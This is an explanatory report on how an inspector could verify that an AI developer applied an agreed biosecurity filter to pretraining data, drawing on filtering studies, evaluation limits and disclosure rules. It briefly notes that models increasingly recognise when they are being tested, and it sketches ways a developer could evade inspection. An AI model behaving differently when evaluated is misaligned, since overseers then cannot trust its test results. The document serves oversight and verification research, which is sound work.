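# Verifying that an agreed hazard filter screened an AI model's pretraining data

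## What an inspector would have to confirm

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the text of a very large collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. If the corpus includes laboratory methods for making a virus more transmissible, the model may learn them. Developers can reduce this risk by removing documents on dangerous subjects before training starts, which is called pretraining data filtering. Some already do this voluntarily. If a treaty, regulator or contract required it, someone other than the developer would have to verify that the developer had complied.

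Suppose a developer that has signed such an agreement declares that it ran the agreed biosecurity filter on all 400 million documents in its corpus, removed 4 million of them and trained its new model on the rest. An inspector arrives after the model has been built and has never seen the corpus, the filter's logs or the training code. The inspector has only the declaration, which contains several claims that could each be true or false independently of the others.

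### Scores, thresholds and errors

Collected text (web pages, journal articles, books, computer code) enters the developer's preparation pipeline at a point engineers call ingestion. A hazard filter runs between ingestion and the start of training. Its main part is usually a classifier, a program that reads a document and scores how likely it is to be hazardous, for instance on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement sets a threshold. Documents that score above it go into the discarded set, and the rest form the retained set. The agreed filter consists of any word lists, the classifier, the threshold and the rules for applying them. Changing any of these parts changes which documents are discarded.

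A threshold of 0.5 excludes an article that scores 0.6, which a threshold of 0.7 would keep. A lower threshold removes more hazardous documents, but also more vaccine research and undergraduate virology, which the developer would like its model to know.

With invented numbers, the declared run might look like this:

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 360,000 | 3,640,000 | 4,000,000 |
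| Retained | 40,000 | 395,960,000 | 396,000,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 399,600,000 | 400,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of documents in a set that are hazardous, here 0.1% of the whole corpus. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, here 360,000 of 400,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. It is only 9% here because the filter also removed 3.64 million harmless documents, which are its false positives. The false negatives, which matter most for safety, are the 40,000 hazardous documents that the filter kept.

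Overall accuracy would be a poor measure to write into an agreement. The filter in the table sorts about 99.1% of documents correctly, but a filter that removed nothing would score 99.9% because almost every document is harmless.

The developer's logs can fill in only the right-hand column of the table. Subject experts must read and judge documents to fill in the other two, and nobody can do that for 400 million documents. Recall is therefore always an estimate, and it depends on how the agreement defines "hazardous".

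### Five claims inside one declaration

The developer's declaration comes apart into five claims:

1. The developer used the agreed filter, in the agreed version and with the agreed threshold.
2. The filter scored every document in the corpus.
3. The developer acted on the filter's decisions, and nobody put a rejected document back.
4. The developer trained the model on the set it presents as retained, and on nothing else.
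5. The filter catches enough of the hazardous material.

Claims 1 to 4 concern whether the developer followed the rule, while claim 5 is about the quality of the rule itself. If the filter is weak, the people who negotiated it may be at fault, and the remedy is a better filter rather than a penalty.

None of the five follows from the others. For example, a developer might raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 because its test models have become worse at biology. Every document would still have a score, the pipeline would discard whatever exceeded the new threshold, and the training data would match the retained set exactly, but the filter would no longer be the agreed one. The same kind of breach could also be benign. If a developer substituted a newer classifier that catches more than the agreed one, it would break the rule but end up with a cleaner corpus, and an inspector who looked only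 at what remained in the corpus would not object.

Coverage can fail without anyone noticing. For example, the classifier might crash on very long files, and the pipeline might treat a missing score as a pass. Three million documents could then enter the retained set unscreened, though no one decided to exempt them. Or the filter might score everything correctly, but a script written to protect an expensive licensed journal collection might put the flagged articles back.

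Even if the retained set contains no hazardous documents, the model may have been trained on an older, unfiltered copy, which an inspector could not discover by examining the retained set alone. A smaller departure would be to train on the retained set and then add a collection of textbooks during annealing, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of data. Finally, a developer may follow the agreed procedure exactly but use a classifier trained only on English examples, which lets hazardous documents in other languages through.

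For AI agreements in general, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the checking of declared AI work into two tasks. The first is to verify that the declaration is accurate, meaning that the developer did the training it describes. The second is to take the declaration as accurate and check whether the declared activity has the properties that the rules require. Both are necessary because a party can lie about what it did, or it can describe a violation truthfully and hope that nobody notices. In the paper's example of honest non-compliance, a developer openly declares training data that contain prohibited biological sequences.

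How the five claims divide between accuracy and properties depends on the wording of the agreement. If the rule is "run this filter on everything and train on the result", most of the work is checking accuracy, meaning whether the run happened as described. The check on properties is then fairly short, since the inspector mainly compares the declared procedure with the agreed one. If the rule is instead "the training data shall contain no documents of this kind", checking properties requires examining the documents themselves, and every false negative becomes a possible violation by the developer. Baker and colleagues do not address whether either rule would make a biological attack less likely, because they treat translating policy goals into technical rules as a separate, open problem.

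In this framework, a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a party that wants to cheat will choose the place where it is least likely to be caught. Even excellent evidence about the filter's version is therefore of little use without evidence that the model was trained on the screened corpus.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for large uses of computing power. They note that a rule covering 90% of a model's training data would be feasible, but a rule covering 100% might not be, because a small amount of computing would be enough to break it. A hazard filter is the harder kind of rule. The 40,000 missed documents in the table make up about 0.01% of the retained set. If a developer deliberately added the same number, the training run would barely change, and methods that rely on sampling and approximation might not distinguish that change from noise.

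All five claims also concern a training run that the developer has declared. They would all remain true even if the developer secretly trained a second model on the unfiltered corpus. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate half of verification, with its own methods.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

An inspector could not confirm filtering just by testing the model, though that would be much simpler than examining the corpus. On WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge useful to a bioweapons effort, a low score would not prove that the data was filtered, nor would a high score rule it out.

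A low score may only mean that the test was weak. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that evaluation methods do not yet cope well with this. Researchers also lack a good basis for predicting how training inputs affect a model's abilities. Scher concludes that test results can prompt an investigation but cannot be definitive evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) had already warned that the science of evaluation was too young to verify many important properties of AI systems, even if the technical problems of secure testing were solved. Baker and colleagues suggest that a dishonest developer might recognise the inspector's questions by their wording or the network address they come from, and arrange special answers.

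Low scores can also have an innocent cause unrelated to the filter. Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, and from outside a refusal looks much like ignorance, even if the pretraining data included everything the filter was meant to remove.

High scores are just as hard to interpret, because they do not show which training data produced them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with and without viral proteins in the data, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the rank correlation between the unfiltered model's predictions and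 laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest. For the model trained only on non-viral proteins, it still rose by 0.071, a little over a third as much. Filtering made a statistically significant difference to this task only in the two largest models, so an inspector could have learned little from the average score alone about whether a smaller model's data had been filtered.

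Later training can also undo a filter's effect on test scores. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models by briefly training them on the viral sequences that the filter had removed. This restored nearly all the lost performance, for about 80 dollars of computing time on the largest model. A model whose pretraining data was perfectly filtered could therefore still score high after some extra training. These are protein models, and the figures may not carry over to chatbots, though Deep Ignorance, by O'Brien and colleagues, found that filtering also causes a selective loss of capability in language models that fine-tuning can reverse.

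The experiment had an unfiltered twin of every model to use as a baseline, but an inspector would not. Maiwald and colleagues run into the same problem with Evo 2, a published genome model whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Other researchers improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes, but nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had not filtered the data.

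Even if a model recited a banned document word for word, that would not prove the document was in its training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models stitched fragments together to reproduce passages that were absent from their training data. A model can also memorise a passage and never produce it when asked. Tests can still justify further investigation. If a supposedly filtered model does startlingly well on questions about pathogens, the inspector has good reason to ask for the logs.

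### Disclosure and outside checking in 2026

Developers often say that they filter their training data, and Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as widely used in production models and as the usual safeguard for models of biology. Outside confirmation is much rarer. Scher writes that developers classify and filter their training data but that this is "typically not verified by an external party". Scher's example is the removal of child sexual abuse material, but a biosecurity filter seems unlikely to receive closer outside attention. Scher also lists review of training data among 28 candidate mechanisms for verifying research restrictions, but notes that the methods for proving which data trained a model still need work before anyone could use them.

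Shen and colleagues explain why disclosure alone is not enough to verify filtering. They distinguish descriptions of a dataset from access to it, and statements about filtering are descriptions. They consider it extremely difficult to check such a statement from the trained model alone. They suggest that regulators could inspect the source code that processes the data. This would help to identify the filter, but an inspector would still need evidence that the code ran on the whole corpus.

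The comparison with food labels is discouraging. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped verifying labels this way. California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, provides weaker oversight. It requires developers to post summaries of their datasets, including how they processed them, but does not assign enforcement to a particular agency or address auditing. Shen and colleagues expect it to be enforced under the state's unfair competition law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation.

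The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the law firm BCLP, the code lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a suitable safety measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* says that signatories keep documentation on each model and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models. For models with systemic risk, the act's most demanding category, they must also send the office a report on risks and safety measures before the model goes on the market.

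A developer in Europe may well have to describe its filter. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, January 2026) says that the model documentation must cover the filtering method, and that this arrangement "relies exclusively on trust", with checks only after someone reports or detects an infringement. The paper is about copyright, and it came out before the Commission's powers to request information and access to models were due to begin, on 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those powers could make the arrangement less dependent on trust if the Commission uses them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) found that developers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological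 risks.

The code's documentation measures also do not apply to qualifying free and open-source models unless those models carry systemic risk. But filtering matters most for open releases, because users who have the weights can remove many other safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

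The newest commitment is a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, which six companies signed in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the administration announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor hired on those terms could in principle ask to see a data filter and its logs, but none of the listed deadlines mentions training data, and the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish.

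## How developers filter biosecurity knowledge out of pretraining data

An agreement can only hold a developer to a filter if the agreement describes that filter exactly, and existing filters differ in what they remove as well as in their settings. Most remove whole documents, a newer design removes individual words, and developers of protein models remove entries from a sequence database. An inspector would have to examine something different in each case.

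### A word list followed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) probably gives the fullest public description of a biosecurity filter for a language model. It comes from a team at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team aimed to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning specialised biology that overlaps with what a weapons effort would need but is fairly harmless in itself. Their working definition was a set of 24,453 scientific papers collected by the makers of WMDP-Bio.

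The team first built a blocklist from part of that set. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, to search 15,231 of the papers for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then used the same model to classify whether each term on its own indicated biological risk. They also dropped terms common across biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the hazardous papers. The final blocklist has 6,178 terms.

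In the first stage of filtering, a program searches every document for these terms and retains any document that contains fewer than two. It retained 91.58% of the pretraining documents this way, so no classifier scored them. This saves computing power, since looking up strings takes almost none. But a hazardous document written in plain language, or in a language other than English, can get through without a classifier assessing its meaning.

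Documents with two or more terms go to the second stage, a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. The team fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them hazardous. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but a web corpus also contains news, lecture transcripts and exam questions. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms, and added about 60,000 documents that Llama labelled, most of them harmless.

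ModernBERT can process at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The pipeline cuts longer documents into chunks, scores each chunk, and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. One section on viral engineering can therefore cause an entire textbook to be removed. The team chose a threshold of 0.0105, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it removed about 5% of the annealing data. At 0.5, the same two stages would have removed about 2%.

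The corpus consisted of 409,935,485 English web documents for pretraining, about 500 billion tokens, and another 89 million documents for annealing. O'Brien and colleagues tested two main versions of the filter. The "strong" filter uses only the blocklist and removes every document with enough listed terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter treats the pretraining data the same way but adds the classifier during annealing to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed, which lowered the share of annealing documents removed to 4.96%.

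Filtering still removed a lot of harmless text. Most of the removed annealing documents came from a collection of scientific papers, and the samples the team read were largely biomedical, public health and virology articles. But the two-stage filter also removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

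The paper states the rule for escalating documents in two conflicting ways. In one sentence, documents with two or more listed terms go to the classifier, but in the next, documents without more than two need no further action, so the treatment of a document with exactly two is unclear. The team's published code can settle the point, but an agreement that copied the paper's wording would be ambiguous. The filtered models also trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, 550 billion, because the team made slightly more than one pass through the smaller corpus. An inspector therefore can't tell from the amount of training a developer reports whether it filtered its data.

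### Anthropic's single classifier

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, August 2025, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. The method that needed the least compute counted the names of dangerous agents and similar terms. Another that needed little compute classified documents by their words and word pairs. Two versions of a compute-intensive method gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, a written set of rules and had it flag violations. A fifth method compared how well two models predicted a document, one of them specialised in harmful CBRN text. If the specialised model did much better, the document was probably harmful. The sixth used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled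 examples.

When Chen and colleagues tested the classifiers on artificial documents, prompted Claude did best and the small fine-tuned model was close behind. They chose the small model because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. They also tried combining the two classifiers in a two-step filter, but models trained on the resulting data were slightly better at the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the test. A classifier's test score is therefore weak evidence that the filter will change what a model learns, and an agreement that chose a filter based on that score could pick the wrong one.

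The final filter removes any document that scores above a tuned threshold, which was 0.939 in the version whose results the team highlights. This threshold can't be compared with the 0.0105 in Deep Ignorance, because the two classifiers distribute their scores differently. An agreement that set a threshold would therefore also need to specify the classifier.

Anyone can read a blocklist and predict which documents it will catch. Anthropic's filter uses an unpublished model, so an inspector would need the model's weights, or at least a supervised way to run it, to check the filter's decision on any document.

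### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Hazardous information can appear in a few lines of an otherwise harmless document, and a model may still learn from them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from English documents that quoted a few French phrases. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the hazardous lines or discard a long, mostly harmless document because of them.

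Their alternative is to mark individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, because models small enough for their budget show measurable medical ability but no measurable dangerous ability. They tried two ways of handling the marked tokens. With loss masking, the model still processes the medical tokens as context for what follows but is not trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never processes it.

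Labels for single tokens hardly exist, so Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They chose 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of them very strongly, or if it sat next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule helps catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where all three words should be filtered. Labelling a full corpus this way would take too much computation, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. It uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a term from virology or from computer security.

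A token filter leaves an inspector with a mask, a yes-or-no mark for every token, instead of a set of discarded documents to sample. For a corpus like that of Deep Ignorance, this would mean 500 billion decisions, one per token, instead of 410 million, one per document. The mask also depends on how the model's software cuts text into tokens, so the agreed filter would have to include the rule for cutting text. Rathi and Radford had to relabel their data because the model that supplied the labels cut words differently from the models they trained, and they marked a whole token as medical even if only part of it was.

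Loss masking is harder to verify than removal. The hazardous text stays in the stored training data and passes through the model, and only an instruction in the training code stops the model from learning to reproduce it. An inspector therefore could not confirm from the data files that the filter was applied. If developers remove the text instead, the placeholders that replace it can be visible in the training data.

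### Excluding viral sequences from protein models

Developers of protein models filter by looking up where each sequence comes from. The developers of ESM3-open, a published protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. In the experiment on protein models described above, Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested exclusion lists. The narrowest covers influenza A. The next four cover, in order, pathogens of concern, viruses that infect humans, viruses that infect eukaryotes, and all viruses. The widest adds non-viral proteins whose sequences closely resemble viral ones. The team trained models with each of the four widest lists excluded.

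A protein counted as viral if a public taxonomy database assigned it to a virus. This design is the easiest of the four to check, because an inspector with the same release of the databases could recompute the exclusion list and compare it with the training data entry by entry, without an expert deciding which sequences are dangerous. The agreement would still have to specify the database release, the similarity cut-off for related proteins, and any manual corrections (Maiwald and colleagues made some). A viral protein with a missing or wrong label would be left off every list except perhaps the widest, which also includes proteins found by similarity search.

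For models with 650 million parameters, filtering with the widest list instead of the list of human-infecting viruses removed 42 times as many entries (4.8% of the database instead of 0.11%), but the loss of skill at predicting viral sequences was only about 1.6 times as large. The same team found that filtering had little effect on the models' skill with viral families left in the data, so a narrow list seems to protect against few viruses beyond those on it.

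### What filtering did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, with the same architecture and number of tokens, and tested them on WMDP-Bio. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore also reported results without the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

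| Accuracy on WMDP-Bio | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 868 questions without shortcuts | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 questions, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

On the last row, both filtered models score roughly at the level of guessing. The multiple-choice rows are harder to interpret, because some of the remaining above-chance performance may reflect skill at taking tests. The team also trained models with the classifier applied throughout training, and others with it applied only in pretraining. On each of the two stricter versions of the test, all four combinations of filters scored within three percentage points of one another, so one could not tell from the scores alone which combination the developer had used.

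Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. At a size they describe as medium, filtering lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Chance is again 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing, which is the 33% relative reduction the team reports. The effect is real, but the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the result is very weak evidence about a frontier model that would score far higher.

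Filtering may be more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the computing power to match the document-filtered model at predicting medical text, and less than a seven-thousandth to match the model trained with token removal. Both gaps grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered protein models also widened with size.

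A filter can affect some virus families much more than others. In the largest protein model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to predict sequences. When predicting the effects of mutations, the model's correlation score fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 viral tests, but by only 0.018 across the nine tests on the family that includes influenza. A filter can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have had, and the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. If the parties to an agreement cared mainly about influenza, even perfect verification of this filter would gain them very little on predicting mutation effects.

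Biology is a favourable subject for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but much less well for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. They tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found them only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data.

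### How cheaply a model can regain the knowledge

The main argument for filtering the pretraining data of open-weight models is that the protection is harder to undo by fine-tuning. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining tend to break within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, going through the hazardous papers twice. They found the filtered models more than ten times as resistant as models with the best added safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, although it quickly undid the added safeguards.

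Overcoming that resistance costs little. Maiwald and colleagues read the Deep Ignorance result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more. They expect the shortage to be of good fine-tuning data instead. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute.

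The disagreement about durability is therefore largely about access to data. Protein data is mostly public. The 80-dollar recovery of the largest protein model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a standard data-centre chip, though that price excludes the work of finding and preparing sequences. Some laboratory know-how has rarely been written down. An attacker might be unable to buy that data at any price, but a web corpus would also contain little of it for a filter to remove.

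A November 2026 study makes document filtering look weaker still. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters, removing the highest-scoring documents until a fifth of all tokens were gone. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. The largest filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, the length of roughly 80 average documents from the Deep Ignorance corpus. A model of the same size needed 230,000 after token filtering.

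The models' sizes alone can't explain the gap between 100,000 and 305 million tokens. Much of it probably comes from differences in what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model predicted medical prose as well as the unfiltered one, and a model may learn a field's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specific questions, which is closer to what a regulator would worry about. Neither experiment measured a dangerous capability, so neither number is the amount of training data needed to restore one.

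Glarou and Jaggi propose a stronger method. Every 50 steps, they interrupted ordinary training for one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, some 20 times as many as after filtering alone. Because this method also trains, in reverse, on part of the discarded set, a developer using it would breach a rule against training on anything but the retained set, even though its model would be harder to misuse. An agreement would have to permit the method explicitly, and an inspector would have to distinguish a step that suppresses knowledge from one that teaches it, when the two can differ by a single minus sign in the training code.

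The evidence conflicts on whether filtered knowledge becomes harder to recover as models grow. In the protein models, the resources needed for recovery rose steeply with size. In Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models, the number of tokens needed fell from 130,000 at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at the largest size.

An attacker may be able to get hazardous answers from a filtered model without retraining it, by putting the relevant text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers and posed them with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. A safeguard added after pretraining, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, blocked this attack. But no combination of defences held when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They note that a person who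 can find the right text can also read it, so the model's help may be limited. This is less reassuring for a model that can connect findings across many papers.

Given these limits, a verified filter is evidence only that a model did not learn the removed material in pretraining, not that it did not learn it in later training. The developer of a closed model controls later training, so an agreement could extend the same checks to annealing and fine-tuning data. It would need to if as few as 80 documents can undo part of the filter's effect. With an open-weight model, nobody can check what users do after release, so verification mainly protects against people who lack the data or the skill to fine-tune. An expensive inspection of such a model would be hard to justify if the missing data can be downloaded for free.

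### What developers disclose about their filters

O'Brien and colleagues reviewed frontier developers' public statements in 2025 and found several mentions of filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. In one of the more specific statements, OpenAI's model card for its August 2025 open-weight model states that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing existing CBRN filters (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, a co-author of Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She said they avoid revealing details of pretraining for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright.

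The 2026 documents are, if anything, vaguer. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that it uses safety classifiers to help prevent or reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content in training. It gives sexual material involving minors as an example but does not mention biology there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers data filtering in one sentence, which states that the data went through the company's processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". OpenAI may well still run a biosecurity filter, but readers can't tell from that sentence whether it does.

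Anthropic, whose researchers published the filtering experiment, discloses no more about its products. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says that it used several cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, "including deduplication and classification", but not what the classifiers looked for. It also says that it treats Sonnet 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons, and that it relies on automated filters to detect and block such requests. Whatever Anthropic removed from the training data was not enough for it to place the model below that threshold.

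Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, produced under European rules, has a field for the removal of illegal content. Anthropic's answer is a single sentence about "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Much hazardous biology is legal to publish, so even a detailed answer in that field could leave out a biosecurity filter. A developer could describe such a filter in the form's optional field for other information about data processing, but Anthropic entered "Not applicable" there.

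## How much hazardous text a filter misses

O'Brien and colleagues tested the Deep Ignorance blocklist on two sets of documents whose labels were already known. On both sets, it caught about 98% of the hazardous documents, and around half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

| Test set | Documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | about 22,700 | 98.02% | 58.28% |
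| The same, plus web documents labelled by a language model | about 30,300 | 98.21% | 44.02% |

At that recall, the filter would miss only 8,000 of the 400,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus described earlier, instead of 40,000. But O'Brien and colleagues measured the blocklist on a collection made up mostly of scientific papers, and it probably does worse on the open web. Other researchers have started to quote the figures as if they held in general use. For example, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a study of training methods that tolerate labelling errors, gives 44% precision at 98% recall as the filter's performance.

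### What the 98% measures

The hazardous documents in the first test set come from 2,444 papers that experts had collected for WMDP-Bio. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote the papers as articles, lectures and exams, which produced about 7,300 more documents. The set therefore contains about 9,800 hazardous documents drawn from only 2,444 independent sources. Most of the harmless documents are general biology papers and rewrites of them.

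The rewrites add less variety than they seem to, because the instructions for articles and lectures required the model to keep all technical terminology, and a blocklist matches only technical terms. A rewritten paper is therefore nearly as easy to catch as the original. Longer documents are also easier to catch, because two listed terms anywhere in a document are enough to flag it, and the list includes fairly ordinary laboratory vocabulary, such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". A full research paper is very likely to contain two listed terms, but a short forum post that explains one step in plain words could easily contain fewer.

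The second test set adds about 7,700 web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B, but the team drew them from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not miss any of them. Recall rose from 98.02% on about 9,780 hazardous documents to 98.21% on about 10,800, but both figures imply roughly 194 misses. The rise comes from how the team chose the sample. Precision fell for the same reason, since all 6,600 or so harmless web documents in the sample count as false positives. Neither recall figure covers hazardous web pages that contain fewer than two listed terms.

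Precision measured on a test set would not carry over to a real corpus even if the test documents were typical, because precision depends on the share of documents that are hazardous. That share is 43% in the first test set. In the pretraining corpus, the blocklist flagged about 34.5 million documents. If 0.1% of that corpus were hazardous, as in the invented example, it would contain about 410,000 hazardous documents, and precision could not exceed 1.2% even if the blocklist found every one. If an agreement adopted 58% precision as a performance standard, the same filter could not meet it in use.

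The table also covers only the first stage, the blocklist. The two-stage filter removes a document only if both the blocklist and the classifier flag it, so their recall rates multiply. If the classifier recognised 90% of the hazardous documents that reached it, the two stages together would catch about 88% of all hazardous documents.

### Can a low exam score stand in for recall?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well their filters classify the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would be too difficult. Filtering brought the model's WMDP-Bio performance down to near chance, and they take this as evidence that recall was high enough.

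A filtered model might do badly only because the filter removed text in exam format, leaving the model unused to multiple-choice questions. To test this, the team fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two percentage points on the WMDP-Bio questions that can't be answered with shortcuts, and the gap between them barely changed, so the filtered model does seem to lack the knowledge.

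A model may also lack hazardous knowledge for reasons other than good filtering. Even with a mediocre filter, a model can score near chance if it is too small, or trained too briefly, to learn from the hazardous documents that remain. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes the same ambiguity. When the model did poorly on short factual questions, the developers had to investigate whether the corpus lacked the relevant documents or the model had failed to learn the facts in them.

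Deep Ignorance trained its models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. On the version that scores each answer option separately, where the filtered models fell to chance, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, only 11 points above chance. Tulu-3 8B, an open model of similar size trained on far more data, scored 49.8% on that version. A model that learns so much more from its data might also have learned something from the documents the filter missed.

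The inference is also partly circular. The blocklist, the labelled test sets and the exam all derive from WMDP-Bio, whose hazardous papers include the ones used to write its questions. If its makers had overlooked a branch of dangerous biology, the filter would not target it and the exam would not cover it. A model trained on a corpus full of such material would then score just as low.

Researchers could test the inference by loosening the filter and seeing when the score rises. The team trained a model with the classifier's threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.0105, so that the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The paper's comparison of filters does not include this model's scores, but the team released the model, so others could test it. If it also scored near chance, a low score would be poor evidence of high recall, because a filter could miss a lot of hazardous text and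 still produce a model with a low score.

For now, the low scores support only the conclusion that the filter caught enough hazardous text to keep this model from learning what this exam tests. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release this model, but it would not support a recall requirement in an agreement that also had to cover larger models.

### A high test score on unrepresentative documents

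Chen and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers by F1, a single number that combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score reaches 1 only when precision and recall are both perfect. Language-model researchers use it widely, but it is a poor measure of a hazard filter because it gives equal weight to a missed weapons protocol and a discarded vaccine paper. An F1 of 0.96 could mean perfect precision and 92% recall, in which case the filter missed 8% of the hazardous text, or it could mean perfect recall and 92% precision.

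Prompted Claude scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94, but combining them did not reduce hazardous knowledge at all (see the previous section).

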